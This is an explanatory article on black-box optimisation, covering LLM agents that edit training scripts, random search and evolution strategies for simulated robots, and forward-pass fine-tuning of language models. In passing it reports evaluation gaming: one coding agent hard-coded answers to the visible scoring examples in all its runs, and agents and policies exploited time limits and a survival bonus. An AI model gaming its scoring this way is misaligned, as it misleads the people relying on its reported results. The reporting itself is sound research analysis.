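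All these results come from one small model, one script and three seeds. The time limit favors the language models because it excludes the time they spent composing proposals. But the agents had no tools for looking up papers or documentation, and the team never tried a leading model on the 14 settings alone. The comparison shows where agents stood in early 2026, and stronger models than Opus 4.6 have since appeared.

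### Do agents redesign models or only tune them?

An agent that can rewrite a script has an advantage over TPE only if it changes things that TPE cannot. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) looked for such changes in 10,469 experiments, which two agents running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out over 27 days. The agents had to build a model that recognised collisions in dashcam videos, scored by average precision, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. They chose among six pretrained models for extracting features from the frames, five kinds of network for combining the frames over time, and various training settings.

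Li split the variation in scores into differences between architectures and differences among runs with the same architecture. Architecture accounted for 94%, which he takes as evidence that the agents did real architecture search. But this share depends heavily on which runs are included, and it fell to 50% when Li used the same number of runs for every architecture. It also measures how much architecture affected the score, not how well the agents chose. One of the feature extractors scored 0.556, barely better than guessing, and including an option that bad makes architecture look important whoever chooses.

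The agents settled on V-JEPA 2, a model pretrained on video. It was one of the six models on the list, so a random draw picks it one time in six, and the best runs in Li's own random search used it too. TPE can also choose from such a list.

Li's comparison with random search favours the agents more than it should. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached 0.985 and random search 0.965, but Li started counting the agents' experiments only after the last of four software bugs had been fixed. By then the agents could draw on the results of about 7,500 earlier runs, while random search started with none. Li found that fixing bugs accounted for most of the improvement over the whole campaign. One bug caused 8,730 experiments to be scored on contaminated test data, and another caused the agents' choice of loss function to be silently ignored. Li's contact address is at the project behind Orze,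 the software that ran the experiments, so an independent repetition would be useful.

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar question with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each agent had four hours to improve the training algorithm in a published research repository. The benchmark then retrained the model from scratch and scored it with a test the agent could not run. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure unchanged and adjusted things like hyperparameters, model capacity or training length.

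The other 122 submissions changed what the model learned from or how it learned. They averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest, on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. When the agents used more reasoning effort, the share of such submissions rose from 8% to 64%. So newer agents can go beyond tuning, but many do not unless they reason more. Chi and colleagues did not run TPE or CMA-ES on these tasks, so it is unclear whether the newer agents would now beat those methods.

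### A surrogate that chooses among the agent's ideas

In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) returned to autoresearch and gave the agent a surrogate, a Gaussian process that predicts a candidate's score from those of similar candidates. The language model picks quantities in the script worth varying and proposes a pool of candidates. The Gaussian process rates each one by expected improvement, and the highest-rated candidate gets the five-minute run. When progress stalls, the language model adds new quantities to the search, including ones from mechanisms it has just written into the script.

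On an H100 GPU, this method lowered the score from 1.0069 to 0.9342. The agent alone levelled off at 0.9767 after about 255 runs, and Yu and colleagues report that the method's improvement was 2.4 times as large as the agent's. They also ran an agent without a surrogate for 875 experiments, and it reached about 0.956. The method's improvement was 1.4 times as large as the one from that longer run.

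The best single change added a memory for short sequences of text, which lowered the score by 0.0275. That is more than the total gain of any method in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, though the two studies used different hardware and starting scores. Adjusting the 14 settings could not have produced this change. The fixed list of settings allowed a fair comparison of search methods, but it also ruled out the kind of change for which a code-editing agent is most useful.

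### What a five-minute limit rewards

Because each run lasts five minutes, any change that fits more training into that time can improve the score. One change that Yu and colleagues kept was a narrower model, which gained 0.0109 because its steps were faster and more of them fit in the run. *AutoScientists* (2026), which used a team of agents on the same task, reports a total gain of 0.0171. More than half of it came from halving the batch size, which roughly doubled the number of weight updates. The agents later removed one of the model's eight layers and gained a little more, because the smaller model completed 14% more steps. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), the gain on a related nanochat task also came largely from fitting more training text into the budget.

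These gains are exploits only if the goal is a recipe for longer training, because a seven-layer model that performs better after five minutes of training may perform worse than the eight-layer one after five hours.

Some changes carry over to larger models. According to gu-log's blog post *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, Karpathy applied about 20 changes that an agent had found on a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. The time needed to match GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classes such nanochat speedups as anecdotal evidence that agents can accelerate AI research.

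Chance can also produce apparent gains. If a new random seed typically moves the score by 0.001, the luckiest of 100 edits that have no effect will look about 0.0025 better than the average. Several of the improvements that the *AutoScientists* agents kept were smaller than that, although their log includes a baseline run for estimating the noise. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a similar loop. The program first measures how much the score varies between seeds, then credits an edit only if the gain exceeds that variation by a set margin. If the result from the first seed is unclear, the program tries a second.

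Running more seeds does not help when an agent writes the answers into its program. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applied Karpathy's loop to recordings of Quran recitation, using two coding agents. Neither agent could change the scoring code, but both could see the results on the examples used for scoring. One agent hard-coded answers to those examples in all three of its runs, and the other never did.

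## Random search for simulated walking robots against gradient methods

Hyperparameter search seldom has a gradient method to compete with, because each score comes from a whole training run. But researchers usually train a policy's weights with gradient methods, so black-box search has to beat those. The usual test is a set of simulated MuJoCo robots that OpenAI distributed with its Gym software, including the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and a three-dimensional Humanoid. In 2017 and 2018, two research groups reported that simple perturbation methods could compete with the gradient methods of the time on these robots.

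### A gradient estimate from two scores

Plain hill climbing ignores the size of a gain. It also simply rejects a change that lowers the score, although the drop suggests that the opposite change might raise it. Mania, Guy and Recht, in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (March 2018), describe a loop that uses both kinds of information. They call it basic random search, although it is closer to hill climbing.

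Let θ be the list of the policy's d weights and r(θ) the reward from one episode. The loop draws a random list δ of d numbers from the standard normal distribution and scores two policies, θ + νδ and θ − νδ, where ν is a small number that sets the size of the change. Then it moves the weights along δ in proportion to the difference:

θ ← θ + α [r(θ + νδ) − r(θ − νδ)] δ

The weights move towards whichever of the two policies scores higher. The step size α is a hyperparameter.

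This resembles gradient ascent because, for small ν, the difference between the two scores is about 2ν times the slope of the objective along δ. Dividing the difference by 2ν and multiplying by δ gives an estimate of the gradient. On the hill from the first section, f(x, y) = −(x − 3)² − (y + 1)², the true gradient at (0, 0) is (6, −2). With ν = 0.1 and δ = (1, 0.5), the two scores are −9.5125 and −10.5125. They differ by 1, so the slope along δ is 5 and the estimate is (5, 2.5). This is about right for x but has the wrong sign for y. A second draw, δ = (0.5, −1), also gives a slope of 5, and an estimate of (2.5, −5). The average of the two estimates is (3.75, −1.25), which has the same direction as the true gradient but is shorter.

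The estimate is correct on average over all draws, not just over those two convenient ones. If g is the gradient, the slope along δ is g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, and the first entry of the estimate is this sum times δ₁. The entries of δ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so δ₁² averages 1 while δ₁δ₂ and the other cross terms average 0. The first entry therefore averages g₁, and the same holds for every other entry.

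If the objective has jumps, or ν is not small, the estimate follows a smoothed objective instead:

r_ν(θ) = average of r(θ + νδ) over all δ

The smoothed score r_ν(θ) is an average of r(y) over points y = θ + νδ, weighted by a bell curve centred on θ. When θ moves, r(y) stays the same and only the weights change, at a rate of δ/ν times their current value. The gradient of r_ν is therefore the average of r(θ + νδ)δ/ν. Since −δ is as likely as δ, the gradient is also the average of −r(θ − νδ)δ/ν, and the mean of these two expressions gives the two-score estimate. The derivation doesn't require differentiating r. If a robot scores 1 for clearing a step and 0 for tripping, the slope of its score is zero almost everywhere, but the share of perturbed policies that clear the step rises gradually as the policy's parameters approach the right values, and the search can follow that rise.

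Smoothing also slightly changes the score being optimized. Nesterov (2011) showed in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that this change is at most νL√d if the score changes by at most L per unit of distance.

### The price of doing without derivatives

Nesterov also explains why researchers had largely given up on methods like this. By the early 1980s, they knew that for any function built from an explicit sequence of differentiable operations, a program could compute all the partial derivatives with at most four times the computation of one evaluation. Backpropagation is the version for neural networks. Changing each weight in turn and measuring the effect takes d + 1 evaluations for d weights, so a policy with 1,000 weights needs 1,001 evaluations instead of the equivalent of at most four.

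The two-score estimate needs only two evaluations however many weights there are, but it is less accurate than the exact gradient. Nesterov proved that its average squared length, for very small ν, is at most d + 4 times that of the true gradient. Most of that length is in directions that don't improve the score, so the search has to take shorter steps. On a smooth objective, a step of size h gains h‖g‖² on average from the slope but can lose up to (L/2)h²(d + 4)‖g‖² to curvature, where L now bounds how fast the gradient changes. The best guaranteed gain is ‖g‖²/(2L(d + 4)). With the exact gradient it is ‖g‖²/(2L), so the random method may need about d + 4 times as many steps.

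Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015) show that random search methods usually need at most d times as many iterations as standard gradient methods, where d is the number of parameters. The result assumes a convex objective, which for a score to be minimised means that every local minimum is also a global one. For smooth objectives, the bound holds even when slopes are estimated from two scores. For objectives with sharp corners, it requires exact slopes along the random directions, and estimating them from two scores raises the factor to d².

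Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied noisy scores in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*. They assumed a convex objective, a bounded region of radius R and gradients whose average squared size is at most G². After k steps, the expected error is on the order of RG/√k with full gradients and RG√d/√k with pairs of scores. Reaching an error of ε with pairs of scores therefore takes on the order of d/ε² steps instead of 1/ε², or about d times as many. They also proved that no method limited to pairs of scores can do better by more than a constant factor, or a logarithmic factor in some settings.

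That rate depends on scoring both candidates under the same random conditions. If each set of conditions allows only one score, the number of steps can grow with d². For a walking robot, using the same conditions would mean giving both policies the same starting posture and disturbances, so that differences in luck don't affect the comparison. A simulator can repeat these conditions by reusing a random seed, but Mania and colleagues define their update with independent randomness in the two episodes.

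Averaging over many directions saves time if they can be evaluated in parallel. Duchi and colleagues showed that with about as many directions per step as there are parameters, the number of steps falls to roughly that of a full-gradient method. The total number of evaluations does not fall, but a large cluster can finish much sooner.

None of these guarantees covers a walking robot, because its reward is not a convex function of the policy's weights. For nonconvex objectives, Nesterov could bound only how fast the search approaches a point where the gradient is zero, and that point may be a poor local optimum.

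### Why policy gradients lose much of the advantage

Random search incurs the penalty of d relative to methods that use exact derivatives, which reinforcement learning rarely has. Backpropagating from the reward to the weights would require derivatives through the simulator, including at the moments when a foot hits the ground. Policy-gradient methods avoid this by making the policy random, so that at each step the agent draws an action from the probabilities its network gives. After the episode, the method makes the chosen actions more likely in proportion to the total reward. Backpropagation computes how the weights affect the probabilities, but the method must still estimate by trial and error how the actions affect the reward.

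Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, compared the noise in the two approaches. For an episode of T actions with total reward R, the simplest estimates are

policy gradient: R × (∇log p(a₁) + ∇log p(a₂) + … + ∇log p(a_T))

perturbed weights: R × δ/ν

where p(a₁) is the probability that the policy gave to its first action. The sum in the policy gradient has T terms that are uncorrelated with one another, so its variance grows almost in proportion to T. An episode of 1,000 steps gives an estimate with about ten times the variance of one from 100 steps, and the method has to average about ten times as many episodes to make up for it. The term δ/ν is the same however long the episode lasts. It does have an entry for every weight, which is where the dimension penalty comes from.

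This argument assumes that single actions have little correlation with the total reward and that both methods explore about equally. In practice, policy-gradient methods also reduce the variance of their gradient estimates. They can discount later rewards, so that each action gets credit only for what follows soon afterwards, or learn a *value function*, a prediction of future reward that can be used to evaluate an action before the episode ends. Both techniques can bias the estimate when actions have lasting effects. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommend perturbing the weights when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value function is available.

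They also argue that the number of weights overstates d. Giving a linear model every input twice doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder, and a perturbation method with suitably rescaled noise behaves exactly as before. In their Atari experiments, larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones.

### OpenAI's evolution strategies

Salimans and colleagues, all at OpenAI, applied an evolution strategy to a policy's weights, scoring n perturbed copies for each update:

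θ ← θ + (α/nν) [r(θ + νδ₁)δ₁ + … + r(θ + νδₙ)δₙ]

Unlike CMA-ES, this method keeps a round distribution of fixed width. It uses perturbations in pairs, δ and −δ, as basic random search does. It also replaces rewards with their ranks so that one unusually good episode cannot dominate an update.

The method's main attraction was its speed on many computers. In a distributed policy-gradient method, each machine has to send a gradient with an entry for every weight. With random search, each machine has the random seeds of all the others and can regenerate their perturbations, so it sends a single number, the reward of its episode. Training the Humanoid to a score of 6,000 took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and ten minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total. Salimans and colleagues put the usual time for reinforcement learning at about a day.

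Evolution strategies often needed more simulated experience than TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Both methods trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. To match the score TRPO reached after five million timesteps, evolution strategies needed 0.3 times as many timesteps on Swimmer and 0.58 times as many on HalfCheetah, but 6.9 times as many on Hopper and 7.9 times as many on Walker2d. On Hopper and Walker2d, they made the first quarter of the progress in about half as many timesteps as TRPO, but fell behind later.

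On Atari games, the method trained for an hour on 720 processors. It beat the published one-day results of A3C, another gradient method, on 23 games and lost on 28. It used about three times as many frames, but needed only about a third as much computation per episode because it has no backpropagation or value function.

The search's success depended heavily on how the network turned inputs into actions. In some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks tended to press the same button whatever was on the screen, so they scored alike and the search had no basis for choosing between them. Salimans and colleagues fixed this by normalising the activity inside the network with statistics from a fixed batch of inputs, which made the early policies more sensitive to their inputs. On Hopper and Swimmer, they divided each action into ten levels for a similar reason.

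### Augmented random search

Mania and colleagues wanted the simplest method that could still solve the walking tasks, so they used a matrix M as the policy instead of a neural network. Each motor command is a weighted sum of the current joint positions and speeds, with the weights given by M. Another group had already trained such linear policies with policy gradients, but it was still unknown whether random search could find them too.

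*Augmented random search* (ARS) starts with every weight in the matrix M at zero. For each update, it draws N random matrices and runs two episodes for each, one with the random matrix added to M and one with it subtracted. ARS makes three additions to the basic loop.

The search first normalises each observation by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. Without this, the same random change in a weight would affect the motors far more for an observation that ranges from 90 to 100 than for one that ranges from −1 to 1. Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for the Humanoid without normalisation.

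Next, it ranks the N directions by the better of their two rewards and keeps the best b, because a direction whose two policies both fall over immediately gives little information about how to walk.

Finally, it divides the step by σ_R, the standard deviation of the 2b rewards it has kept. As the Humanoid improves, rewards spread out, because a small change to a good walker can make it fall early and lose most of its score. Without the division, the steps after 300 updates would have been about a thousand times as long as those at the start. The complete update is

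M ← M + (α / (b σ_R)) × sum over the best b directions of [r₊ − r₋] δ

where r₊ and r₋ are the rewards with δ added and subtracted. For the Humanoid, N and b were both 230, so each update used 460 episodes, and the search took about 310 updates to reach a score of 6,000.

When b is smaller than N, the update no longer averages over all N directions, so the argument that it follows the gradient of a smoothed objective no longer applies. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that without theoretical work they cannot be certain what keeping only the best directions does.

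### Episodes and computing time

The next table shows how many episodes each method took to reach a set score, averaged over three random seeds. The first three columns of numbers show ARS as its parts are added. The natural gradient is a policy-gradient method that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour. Its column gives the better result from two kinds of policy.

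| Task | ARS, reward scaling only | With normalised observations | With best directions too | Natural gradient | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 427 | 427 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 89,493 | 3,013 | 1,973 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,240 | 2,720 | 1,707 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 392,000 | 89,600 | 24,000 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 101,066 | 60,533 | 20,800 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
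| Humanoid | not reached | 142,600 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

The full method needed fewer episodes than the natural gradient on five of the six tasks, though only slightly fewer on Walker2d, where TRPO was faster than both. It also used about 5 to 23 times fewer timesteps than OpenAI's evolution strategies on the four tasks where both had results.

ARS did less well against *soft actor-critic*, a newer gradient method that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. After ten million timesteps on HalfCheetah, soft actor-critic scored about 11,500 and ARS 5,024. Soft actor-critic also led on Ant, by about 2,500 to 2,072. ARS led on Hopper and Walker2d, where the comparisons stopped after two million and five million timesteps respectively. The soft actor-critic scores are approximate because Mania and colleagues read them off published graphs.

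The abstract describes ARS as at least 15 times more computationally efficient than the fastest competing methods, but the results section gives the figure as "up to" 15 times. The comparison comes from the Humanoid alone. On one machine with 48 processors, half of 100 ARS runs reached a reward of 6,000 within 21 minutes, which is about 16 processor hours. Evolution strategies took ten minutes on 1,440 processors, or 240 processor hours. On two other machines, ARS needed 12 and 17 processor hours, so the ratio varied from about 14 to 20. The two methods also ran on different hardware, and part of the reduction comes from replacing a neural network with a single matrix, which needs much less computation for each action.

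### A hundred seeds

Most papers at the time reported results from fewer than ten random seeds. Because ARS took little compute, Mania and colleagues repeated it with 100 new seeds per task, using the settings they had chosen with the original three seeds. It succeeded on about 70% of seeds on every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded on 20%. On the Humanoid, the fastest tenth of runs on the 48-processor machine took at most ten minutes, while a quarter took more than 45.

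In the NeurIPS version of their paper, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania and colleagues conclude that the usual way of assessing performance on these tasks is optimistic. Choosing settings and reporting results on the same seeds makes the problem worse. A method that succeeds on 20% of seeds has less than a 1% chance of succeeding on three out of three. But a researcher who tries 100 settings on the same three seeds has about a 55% chance of finding at least one that succeeds on all three, even if every setting has the same 20% success rate, assuming they succeed or fail independently. Reported episode counts also leave out the episodes spent on tuning. Mania and colleagues recommend using separate versions of a task for tuning and evaluation, the equivalent of a held-out test set.

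### Paid to stand still

The rewards for Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and the Humanoid include a survival bonus, a fixed number of points for every timestep in which the robot has not fallen. The Humanoid's bonus is 5 points, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 timesteps earns it 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright.

ARS found policies that made the robots stand still for a thousand timesteps and collect the bonus. This is an exploit in the sense of the first section, because the bonus was meant to support walking and the policies earned it without walking. ARS later found Humanoid policies that scored higher, averaging more than 11,000. Standing still is probably a local optimum. A policy that tries to walk and falls after 100 timesteps collects only 500 points of bonus, and the difference between its score and the score for standing still pushes the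 weights back towards standing.

Mania and colleagues suspect that the bonus was meant for policies with random actions, which gradient methods commonly use. Such a policy keeps moving whether or not movement earns reward, so it can hardly settle into standing still. ARS policies can, because they always respond to the same observation with the same action. The bonus may therefore have helped gradient methods, but it trapped ARS in policies that stand still.

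To fix this, Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus for standing from the reward during training and restored it for the final evaluation, to keep their scores comparable with other papers'. The bonus also made some earlier results hard to interpret. One study had counted the Humanoid as solved at 2,500 points, which a robot can earn by standing for half an episode. Another used 5,280, not far above the reward for standing still throughout. Mania and colleagues set their threshold at 6,000, as Salimans and colleagues had.

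With the bonus removed, ARS still produced some odd gaits. On seeds where training was slow, the Humanoid hopped on one leg, walked backwards or travelled in a swirling motion. Salimans and colleagues had also seen the Humanoid walk sideways and backwards, but never with TRPO, and took this as a sign that perturbing weights explores more widely than randomising actions. These gaits do move the robot, so they count as exploits only if the designers wanted it to walk like a person.

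### How much the result says about random search

NIPS (2018), the conference now called NeurIPS, published its three reviews of the paper. Two were favourable, and one of those reviewers called the evaluation extremely thorough. The third reviewer objected that the authors "tweak and customize algorithms to specific problems", and argued that plain random search should have come close to reinforcement learning to show that the tasks were too easy. The reviewer's reasoning was that specialised methods often do well on the problems they were made for, while the strength of more complex methods is their generality. The reviewer also found it strange to use one version of ARS for Swimmer and others elsewhere, and remained unconvinced after the authors replied.

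The episode counts support part of this objection. With reward scaling alone, ARS failed on the Humanoid and needed 392,000 episodes on Walker2d. ARS also used settings chosen separately for each task, while Salimans and colleagues used the same settings for all their MuJoCo tasks, apart from one on-off choice. Removing the survival bonus required someone to notice what the robots were doing. But none of the three additions contains any knowledge of legs or walking, and the version with normalised observations beat both gradient methods on Hopper and HalfCheetah without selecting the best directions.

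In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht suggests that such simple policies succeed because the benchmarks reward exploiting MuJoCo's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk. If so, a high score from any method would be weak evidence of how well a policy would work on a physical robot. The joint paper also raises the possibility that one method might look better than another only because it exploits peculiarities of the simulator.

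Mania and colleagues also tested ARS on a *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard control theory problem whose best solution is known. The state of the system is a list of numbers that changes by a fixed linear rule plus random noise, and the controller has to keep both the state and its own effort small. In their example, the state has three numbers and slowly grows out of control if left alone. ARS found a nearly optimal controller, but a method that first estimated the linear rule from data and then calculated the controller from it needed orders of magnitude fewer samples. On this problem, that reduction was far larger than any gained by choosing between methods that search without learning the rule.

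Random search also had trouble with the larger robots when the reward had to be learned. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) used a similar method to train linear policies to copy demonstrations. The method was competitive on several MuJoCo tasks, but not on Ant or the Humanoid within a reasonable training time. These comparisons all date from 2017 to 2020, so they don't show how random search would compare with the gradient methods of 2025 and 2026 in the simulators of those years.

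## Random perturbation of language-model weights

Since 2023, several groups have successfully used random perturbation on language models, which have billions of weights, compared with a few thousand in a linear policy for the Humanoid. Their success is unexpected if a perturbation method needs about d times as many steps as a gradient method, where d is the number of weights, because a model with 7 billion weights would then need about 7 billion times as many steps. Nearly all of these groups *fine-tune*, meaning they start from a model already trained by backpropagation and adjust it for a particular task.

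### Training in the memory of a forward pass

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, a memory-efficient version of the two-score method from the previous section. Each step uses only one random direction.

Randomly perturbing the weights is attractive because it saves memory. A forward pass, which runs the model on an input, needs memory for little more than the weights. Backpropagation also has to keep each layer's intermediate results and a gradient for every weight, and Adam, the usual optimiser, adds two running averages per weight. For OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, training this way takes 12 times the memory of a forward pass, according to *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2024). *FZOO* (2025) reports a total of 633 gigabytes for the 30-billion-weight version.

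MeZO keeps this advantage by storing only the seed of the random number generator, as *Addax* (2024) explains. Storing the random direction itself would lose much of the advantage, because 7 billion random numbers at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes. The program sets the seed, adds a little noise to each weight in turn and scores the model. It then resets the seed to produce the same noise again, subtracts twice that noise from the weights and scores the model a second time. A third pass restores the original weights and makes the update. Salimans and colleagues had earlier used seeds to avoid sending noise between machines.

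Malladi and colleagues reported that MeZO performed comparably to backpropagation on multiple tasks. It could also raise accuracy directly, although accuracy has no useful derivative. On six language tasks with a 350-million-weight model, however, *AdaMeZO* (2026) reports an average of 64.8% for MeZO and 73.0% for backpropagation. The gap was about one percentage point on one sentiment task and nearly 18 on sorting questions by topic.

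*FZOO* reports that MeZO also usually needs tens of times more steps than Adam, which is still far less than billions of times more. Malladi and colleagues report that MeZO cuts GPU-hours by up to half. Both figures can be right, since a step without backpropagation takes less compute and the model fits on fewer GPUs.

### Why the penalty is not seven billion

Malladi and colleagues explain the difference by *low effective rank*, which means that the objective curves sharply in only a few directions. The bound in the previous section assumed the worst, that every direction is as sharply curved as the sharpest one. Let L be the curvature in the sharpest direction, and let r be the total curvature over all directions divided by L. For very small perturbations, a random step of size h then loses at most about

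(L/2) h² (r + 2) ‖g‖²

to curvature, where g is the gradient. The number of weights has dropped out, and r has taken its place. Suppose that 100 directions have curvature L and the other 7 billion are a hundred-millionth as sharp. Then r is 100 + 70 = 170, and the method needs roughly 170 times as many steps as one with exact gradients. Most of each random step is wasted, but the waste does little harm because the score hardly changes in those directions.

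Pretraining makes this plausible. A pretrained model can already do most of what the task requires, especially if a prompt states the task in ordinary language, so fine-tuning has little left to change. Consistent with this, *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* finds that MeZO falls notably behind backpropagation without a prompt. A 2026 study by Liang and others adds support, finding that fine-tuning objectives curve in few dimensions. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites that study to help explain why small populations are enough.

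### Thirty copies at a time

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied OpenAI's evolution strategy to every weight of models with up to 14 billion weights. Most of the team works at the AI laboratory of Cognizant, an IT services company. They left out the paired perturbations and the ranking of rewards, to show that the plain method was enough. One update goes as follows:

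1. Draw 30 random seeds, one for each perturbed copy of the model.
2. For each seed, add noise with standard deviation 0.001 to the weights, one layer at a time.
3. Let the perturbed model answer the training questions, always choosing its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and record the average reward.
4. Reset the seed and subtract the same noise.
5. Rescale the 30 rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
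6. Regenerate each copy's noise from its seed, multiply it by the copy's rescaled reward, and add the average over all copies, times a step size of 0.0005, to the weights.

With three copies instead of 30, rewards of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36 are normalized to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the noise for a particular weight was 0.5, −1 and 1.5 before scaling, the average product of noise and normalized reward is about 0.41, and the weight goes up by 0.0002.

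Thirty random draws give very little information about a gradient with 7 billion entries. On average, the update is within 0.004 degrees of a right angle to the true gradient, so nearly all of it is noise. Updates of this kind still raised scores substantially. The main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The reward depends only on the final answer.

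Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies (ES) with the reinforcement learning methods that developers normally use for such tasks. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and uses backpropagation to make the tokens of the better answers more likely. PPO typically uses a second model that predicts reward to help judge answers, and Dr.GRPO is a modified GRPO. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 test problems solved. For GRPO, it shows the best of three versions.

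| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

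Every method had the same number of evaluations. ES made 500 updates, each using 30 copies of the model that answered 200 training questions, for a total of 3 million answers. ES used the same settings for all seven models.

The margin depends heavily on how the competing methods are implemented. The smallest Qwen model reached 0.5% with one implementation of GRPO and 13.0% with another, from a library called VERL. Qiu and colleagues report tuning PPO and the weaker GRPO implementation for each model, but they ran the VERL versions at fixed settings, so the strongest competing methods might have scored higher with tuning.

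ES did not clearly outperform reinforcement learning in mathematics. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, ES raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 53.0% to between 76.6% and 80.6%, while three published models trained by reinforcement learning scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set and chose which ES models to report by their scores on the test problems, which somewhat inflates the reported ES results.

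### A replication, and what the noise does to old skills

Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using VERL's implementation of GRPO. ES came within three or four percentage points of GRPO, but they did not find the advantage on Countdown that Qiu and colleagues had reported. They suggest that differences in GRPO implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the discrepancy. They still consider ES a promising way to train without gradients.

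Their main finding was that ES made the models forget earlier abilities much more than GRPO did. They attribute this to larger changes spread over more of the weights. This is easy to believe, because even if the rewards carried no information, 500 of Qiu and colleagues' updates would move each weight by about 0.002, twice the size of the perturbations. Qiu and colleagues found that, for most of their models, the weight changes on Countdown were hard to distinguish from a random walk. These changes did not harm the Countdown score, since the search kept its gains, but that score does not measure the models' other abilities.

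One successor comes from Qiu's own group. The model page for *Qwen2.5 Math 7B ES* describes it as evidence that ES raises the share of problems solved on the first attempt without narrowing the range of problems solved in several attempts. According to that page, reinforcement learning concentrates the model's answers on its single best guess.

RandOpt, the method in *Neural Thickets* (2026), returns to the simplest form of random search. It draws 5,000 perturbations around the pretrained weights in one batch and selects among them by score, with no sequence of updates. The ES runs in the same study used about as many candidates, in 167 rounds of 30. By the formula from the first section, 5,000 draws have a 95% chance of including a good candidate if just 0.06% of the perturbed models are good. For a network with random initial weights, that share would be practically zero. *Neural Thickets*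 argues that pretraining leaves specialists in many tasks densely packed around the pretrained weights.

### Cheaper noise

Seeds save memory, but every perturbed copy still needs its own pass through the model, which wastes most of a GPU's capacity. A GPU is fast when it fetches a weight from memory once and uses it for many inputs, but each perturbed weight is used by only one copy. Qiu and colleagues avoided this waste by having each of their 30 copies answer hundreds of questions.

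Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, changed the noise instead. Most of a network's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix M with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary noise has 16.8 million entries. Their method, EGGROLL, can use *rank-one* noise, which takes just two random lists of 4,096 numbers, a and b. The noise in row i and column j is aᵢ × bⱼ. For an input u, the perturbed layer computes

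(M + σabᵀ)u = Mu + σa(b·u)

where σ is the size of the perturbation. M is the same for every copy, so the GPU can compute Mu for the whole population in one large multiplication. Each copy then adds its own list a, scaled by a single number. For models with billions of weights and large populations, training ran about a hundred times faster than with ordinary noise, and at up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model.

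Although only 8,192 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries of the rank-one noise, the entries still average zero, have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. The gradient argument in the previous section relies only on these properties. Each copy's noise has rank one, but the update adds up the noise of the whole population and can change the matrix in any direction. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that for a matrix of width 4,096 and a locally linear objective, rank-one noise adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate. They also replace EGGROLL's pairs of opposite perturbations with single ones, so that each direction needs only one evaluation instead of two. Given equal time, this version did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning settings and significantly worse in none.

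### More answers in the same time

Qiu and colleagues gave each method the same number of evaluations, whereas Sarkar and colleagues gave each method the same hardware and time. On Countdown with a 1.5-billion-weight model and one GPU, EGGROLL reached 35% and GRPO 23%. But EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO had room for only 64 because backpropagation needs memory. EGGROLL made 618 updates and GRPO 915. If each update used one full batch, EGGROLL went through nearly 11 times as many answers, so it may well have learned less from each one.

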